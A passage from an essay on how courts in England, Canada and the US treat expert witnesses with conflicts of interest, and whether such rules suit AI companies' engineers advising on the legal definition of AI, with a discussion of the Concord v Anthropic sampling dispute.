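These duties draw heavily on *The Ikarian Reefer*, a 1993 shipping case in which Mr Justice Cresswell listed the responsibilities of expert witnesses. His list, which *Meadow v General Medical Council* cites, begins with the principle that expert evidence should be independent and "should be seen to be" so. Applied strictly, this principle would bar any employee of a party from serving as an expert witness.

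The Court of Appeal rejected such a strict test in Factortame (No 8) in 2002. The judges held that an interest in the outcome does not automatically bar an expert, though the court should be told of it as soon as possible. They noted that holding experts to the apparent bias standard used for judges would "inevitably exclude an employee". The government's experts in that litigation worked for another ministry, and nobody had tried to exclude them for it. The court was much stricter about experts whose pay depends on their side winning, and expected to allow this only in "a very rare case indeed".

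In *Rowley v Dunlop & Anor* (2014), Mr Justice David Richards of the England and Wales High Court sorted the most common ties by their usual effect.

| Expert's tie | Usual effect in England | How it applies to the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Financial interest in the outcome | The court rarely admits the evidence | Her shares, if losing the case would reduce their value |
| Conflicting duty | Depends on the circumstances | Her duties to her employer |
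| Personal or other connection | The court normally admits the evidence but may give it less weight | Her job and her colleagues |

Her shares could therefore be a bigger problem than her job. None of these judgments deals with employee shares, which are commonly part of pay at AI companies. A few shares in a huge company would probably matter much less than a founder's stake in a start-up that the lawsuit could ruin.

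The main English authority on disclosure is the Court of Appeal's *Toth v Jarman* (2006), in which a father who sued a doctor after his son's death complained that a medical expert had not disclosed a conflict of interest. Thompsons' *Withdrawal of admission subject to restrictions*, a law firm's summary, explains that an expert should disclose a possible conflict when the other side first receives the report. The expert's CV should list any job or activity that might raise one. According to a summary of *Toth v Jarman*, the court will probably decline to act on the evidence if the conflict is material or significant.

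Litigation Letter's *Expert's conflict of interest* reports that the judges also wanted the committee that writes the court rules to consider a standard declaration about conflicts. The practice direction's list of what a report must contain still doesn't include one. Some experts volunteer one anyway. The accountant in Rowley stated that he knew of no conflict, although his business partner was a director of a company that would receive 30% of any damages. The judge agreed that the directorship was not a conflict, but criticised the accountant for not mentioning it. In the judge's view, the partners' discussion of whether there was a conflict showed that they had something to disclose.

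An expert witness who hides a connection to a party risks more than one who discloses it. In *EXP v Barker* (2017), a patient argued that a radiologist, Dr Barker, had missed an aneurysm on her brain scan. Dr Barker's expert, Dr Molyneux, had trained him for two and a half years, written a paper with him and helped him become a consultant. Neither man disclosed this, although the court had ordered experts to report anything that might raise a conflict, and the full extent of their connection emerged only in cross-examination. The trial judge saw some force in Molyneux's opinion but no longer trusted his independence, and preferred the patient's expert. The Court of Appeal upheld the decision and thought the judge could properly have excluded Molyneux's evidence.

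### Canada

In White Burgess, shareholders sued their company's former auditors for negligence. Their expert was a partner in the accounting firm whose work had raised doubts about the auditors. The auditors argued that she could be personally liable if the court rejected her firm's approach. The first judge excluded her evidence because an expert must "be seen to be" independent, but the Supreme Court of Canada disagreed and admitted it.

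In Canada, an expert witness must be aware of her duty to be fair, objective and non-partisan, and be able and willing to carry it out. Otherwise, the judge must exclude her evidence. Gowling WLG's *Supreme Court Clarifies Requirement of Independence* notes that this threshold is "not onerous". Once she meets it, the judge can still consider her ties when weighing the risks and benefits of admitting the evidence and deciding how much to rely on it. Hicks Morley's *SCC Clarifies Test for Qualifying as an Expert Witness* (2015) explains that an appearance of bias alone affects only how much weight the evidence gets.

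Canadian judges have excluded an expert who was the defence lawyer's father and another who would lose 40% of his pay if his side lost. Ordinary employment by a party is usually not enough to exclude an expert. In Ontario the engineer would also have to sign a form confirming that she had followed her duty to the court in forming her opinion, according to *Bias The Disqualification of an Expert Witness* (2026).

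The Canadian court's "acid test" is whether the expert would give the same opinion if the other side had hired her. This is a useful question to ask the engineer. If her company's brochures called the software "AI-powered", the customer's lawyer would certainly ask why she had changed her mind.

### The United States

American federal courts are the most tolerant of the three. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the developer would have to show that the engineer's knowledge would help the court and that she had enough facts and had applied reliable methods reliably. The rule does not require her to be independent. According to White Burgess, an expert's independence affects only the weight of the evidence in American courts, and a party may even testify as an expert in its own case. Australian courts also generally treat independence as a question of weight.

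The disclosure rules require less from some employees than from outside experts. Under Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an expert hired for a case must provide a report that includes her opinions, the data behind them, her publications from the past ten years, the cases in which she testified in the past four years, and her pay. An employee of a party must do this only if her job regularly involves giving expert testimony. If an AI developer calls one of its ordinary engineers as an expert, it need only disclose the subject of her testimony and a summary of her facts and opinions.

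This makes some sense because the engineer obviously works for the developer. But a summary might not reveal her shares or a bonus, so the customer's lawyers would have to question her about those in a deposition or in cross-examination.

Rule 706 allows a federal judge to appoint an expert, whom both sides may question. Judges rarely use it, mostly because they expect each side to expose weaknesses in the other's evidence.

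### Concord v Anthropic

A recent American case tested expert evidence from a developer's employee, though on statistics rather than on the definition of AI. Concord Music Group and other music publishers sued Anthropic in October 2023 over its use of song lyrics to train Claude. In March 2025 a federal court in California ordered Anthropic to hand over a representative sample of Claude conversations, which would help show how often users asked for lyrics. The parties could not agree on the size of the sample.

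Anthropic submitted *Declaration of Olivia Chen in Support of Anthropic's Sampling Proposal* (Chen, 2025), a statement by one of its data scientists. Chen named her employer in the first sentence and set out her qualifications, including a master's degree in statistics. Libertarian Guide's *Judge Strikes Part of Anthropic (Claude.AI) Expert's Declaration* reports that the judge's order called her "Anthropic's expert", although this was a dispute over evidence before any trial.

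Chen used a standard formula for the sample needed to estimate how common something is in a very large dataset:

n = Z² × (1 − p) / (E² × p)

Here n is the number of records, p is the expected share of conversations that ask for lyrics, and E is the acceptable error as a proportion of p. Z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Chen assumed that one conversation in 10,000 asked for lyrics (p = 0.0001) and accepted an error of 25%, which gives

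n = 3.8416 × 0.9999 / (0.0625 × 0.0001) ≈ 614,595.

Anthropic therefore considered its offer of 1 million records more than enough. The publishers wanted 25 million, and Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen ordered 5 million (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Magistrate Judge van Keulen strikes part of Anthropic's Olivia Chen's declaration*, 2025). If Chen's assumption about p is right, the same formula gives the error for each sample.

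| Sample | Who chose it | Expected requests for lyrics | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Anthropic | 100 | about 20% |
| 5 million | The judge | 500 | about 9% |
| 25 million | The publishers | 2,500 | about 4% |

The formula is not in dispute, but it can't determine how much error is acceptable, which depends on how precise the answer must be and how much work it is worth. Anthropic had an interest in a small sample and the publishers in a large one. Law360's *Did AI Co. Anthropic's Expert Cite AI-Hallucinated Study?* reports that at a hearing in May, the judge thought Chen's 25% was probably "too large". Advice on definitions can also combine sound mathematics with a debatable choice. An engineer can show that a logistic regression is simpler than a large neural network, but not how simple a system must be before the law should ignore it.

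Chen had written that statisticians widely accept a 25% error for very rare events, and had cited three works. At the hearing, 13 days after Anthropic filed her statement, the publishers' lawyer said one of the works did not exist. In a declaration by one of its lawyers, Anthropic (2025) called the error "an honest citation mistake". The article was real, and the link, journal, volume, page numbers and year were correct, but the author and title were wrong. Fortune (2025) reports that Claude had supplied the wrong author and title. The lawyers had been using it to format the citations, and their manual check had missed the error.

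The judge struck out the paragraph that relied on the article. She also found that the error undermined the credibility of the whole statement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Partly Strikes Anthropic Expert's Report, Citing AI Error* (2025). That finding was harsh on Chen, since her lawyers had introduced the error. But the judge did not treat Chen's job at Anthropic as a reason to reject her evidence, which is consistent with American law.

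The case also shows why it helps to have an opponent check an expert's evidence. The publishers had a reason to look up Chen's footnotes, and they found an error that Anthropic's own lawyers had missed. An official with hundreds of consultation replies to read is much less likely to check footnotes. The lawsuit was still going in August 2026, when the digital rights group EFF filed its *Amicus Curiae Brief of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) in support of Anthropic's request for judgment without a trial.

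### The same engineer outside court

The engineer could join an OECD expert group if a government or Business at OECD nominated her, or if the group's co-chairs or the OECD's staff invited her. The OECD's 2024 terms for its network of AI experts would require her to use her judgement regardless of her own interests and those of the body that appointed her. This resembles an expert witness's duty to the court, but it is hard to expect of someone a business organisation has sent to represent business.

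Under the terms, members must also avoid even the appearance of a conflict. A member with a conflict may either sit out the discussions it affects or "appoint an ad-hoc replacement". Members must report conflicts to the co-chairs and staff, who handle them case by case. But the clause does not bar the engineer from appointing a colleague at the same company, which would remove the influence of her shares but not of her employer's interest.

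The OECD may publish a summary of a meeting without naming who made each point, and members may not release the papers themselves. A reader could learn, for example, that experts considered logistic regression too simple to be AI without learning that one of them sold software based on it. These terms date from 2024, so they do not show what rules applied to AIGO, the group behind the 2019 definition.

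The European Commission's general rules for expert groups, adopted in 2016, distinguish between members who sit in a personal capacity and members who represent an organisation. An engineer at an AI company who sat in a personal capacity would have to declare her interests, such as shares in the company, and the Commission would publish her declaration. It could also exclude her from a discussion or from the whole group. If she represented her company, she would not have to make a personal declaration, but the company would have to join the EU's register of lobbyists. The High-Level Expert Group on AI had both kinds of members.

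On a standards committee, the engineer could help write the definition and even edit the document. On JTC 21, other members could object to her wording, but the committee's confidentiality rules would keep her name and employer from outsiders.

The engineer could not join the AI Act's scientific panel. Article 68 requires panel members to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models, and to declare their interests publicly. The panel mainly advises on general-purpose models, so it would probably not consider her software anyway. The Act gives industry seats on a separate advisory forum.

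| Setting | Who must disclose | Who can challenge the adviser | Who hears an opposing expert | Who publishes the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English court | The expert, as early as possible | The other side | The judge, if she allows one | The judge gives reasons in a judgment |
| Canadian court | The expert, who in Ontario signs a form | The other side | The judge or jury | The judge gives reasons in a judgment |
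| US federal court | The party calling the expert, with less detail for most employees | The other side | The judge or jury | The court, in public filings unless it seals them |
| OECD expert group | The member, to the co-chairs and staff | Other members, informally | The group, if it has a member who disagrees | The OECD, if it chooses, usually without names |
| Commission expert group | Members in a personal capacity | The Commission | The group, if it has a member who disagrees | The Commission, in minutes and reports |
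| Standards committee (JTC 21) | Nobody, to the public | Other members | The working group, if it has a member who disagrees | Standards bodies publish the final text only |
| AI Act scientific panel | Every member, in public | The Commission | The panel, if it has a member who disagrees | The Commission publishes the declarations, but not necessarily all the advice |

Courts accept experts with conflicts because the other side can question them. In English courts, an assessor advises the judge directly and the parties can't cross-examine her, but they may object to her before the court appoints her. The scientific panel's strict rule makes sense for a similar reason, since no opponent questions its members' advice. Advisers on OECD groups and standards committees can have an employee's conflict of interest and, like assessors, not face cross-examination.

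### Whether court rules suit policy advice

A developer could object that much of the necessary knowledge exists only inside companies, since nobody else may know how it trained a model or what data it used. Engineering has the same problem. *Wembley*, an article by the law firm CMS on evidence from in-house professionals, notes that in technical fields the people with real expertise often have an interest in the outcome. The Academy of Experts gives the example of an architect suing for his fees who could still offer an opinion on what his work was worth.

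This is a convincing reason not to ban developers from advising, and barring their employees from advising on a definition would be stricter than the rules in any of the three courts. But it doesn't justify exempting developers from disclosure or challenge, because courts that admit the architect also let the other side question him.

The developer could also object that policy advice is openly partisan. Nobody mistakes a software trade association's letter for neutral evidence, so making the association promise to be impartial would achieve little. This objection is strong for public consultations but weaker for expert groups, which ask members to be objective and present their conclusions as expertise. It barely applies to a committee that keeps its members' employers confidential.

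A more serious difficulty in borrowing court rules is that some people affected by a definition of AI have no one representing them when it is written. A lawsuit has at least two sides, and each can usually find an expert, but a job applicant whom a hiring tool will reject next year does not know that anyone is defining AI and has no lawyer in the meeting. Court procedure is also slow and expensive. The parties in Concord needed written statements, a hearing, an explanation and an order to settle the size of one sample. A committee with dozens of terms to define could not spend that much effort on each.

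### Disclosure and its effects

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to copy. An institution could publish every adviser's employer, shares, clients and research funding next to the advice. The rule from Rowley, that an adviser should disclose any tie she has had to think about as a possible conflict, would be a sensible starting point.

The evidence that disclosure improves decisions is mixed. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised discounted the advice, but not by enough, and made worse estimates than people who had not been told about the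 conflict.

Readers can also be too skeptical of sources with a financial interest. In a 2012 experiment, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues gave American doctors summaries of hypothetical drug trials. The doctors trusted a trial less if a drug company had paid for it, even when its methods were rigorous. If officials reacted the same way, they might ignore an AI company's engineer who was right about how a product worked.

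Neither experiment involved AI or people drafting laws. Officials have more time than participants looking at a jar of coins, and they can ask other experts. The results suggest that disclosure helps most when someone uses it to check the advice. In EXP v Barker, the relationship between the two doctors mattered because the patient's lawyer could ask about it and the judge could believe another expert instead.

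### Paired experts and publicly paid experts

An English court can order opposing experts to meet and write down what they agree on, what they disagree on and why. Lawyers normally stay away, and the experts don't need their clients' permission to sign. The judge can then question them together and let them question each other.

This would be fairly easy to copy. Before defining an AI system, the Commission could have asked a bank's engineer and an independent computer scientist to write two pages on logistic regression. They would almost certainly have agreed that a program derives the numbers in the regression formula from data. They might have disagreed about whether that goes beyond "basic data processing", and the Commission would then have had to explain which of them it believed.

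Paired experts can still share a mistake or an interest. Getty and Stability AI agreed that Stable Diffusion did not store its training images, so the judge had no reason to test the point. An institution should therefore choose experts whose interests differ, such as one from a developer and one who works for people affected by its products.

Public money could pay for a second expert. English judges can tell both sides to share a single expert, and can also appoint assessors, who are sometimes paid from public funds. The EU has a scientific panel of independent specialists, and a similar body could advise on definitions.

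Independence has drawbacks too. An academic who has never worked for a developer may not know how the newest models work, and one who has may still own shares in the company or hope to return to it. University research also often depends on company money. Paying advisers with public money removes one source of bias, but an institution still needs them to declare their interests, and it still needs a second opinion.

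### Separating description from drafting

Courts let experts explain a technology but leave the legal meaning of words to judges. An institution could similarly ask developers to describe how their products work and have its own officials write the definition. The officials could then show the developers the draft and ask which products it covers, without letting them edit it.

In English courts, if one side has information that the other can't reasonably get, the judge may order that side to write it down and share it. Under the Ministry of Justice's practice direction, the document must include enough detail about the facts, tests and assumptions behind the information for the other side to interpret it properly. A regulator could ask a developer for a similar document and publish it, leaving out real trade secrets.

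In the hiring example, the engineer would report that a program calculated the formula from records of past hires, that the formula's numbers stay fixed after release, and that recruiters see a score for each applicant. Other engineers could check all of this. She would not decide whether the software "infers", because that word determines whether the law applies to her employer.

The division would be imperfect because a technical description can contain a legal argument. For example, the financial association AFME called regression "basic data processing", the AI Act's phrase for what does not count as AI. Officials could reduce this problem by asking for the technical facts before they circulate any draft, when advisers do not yet know which description would exempt their products.
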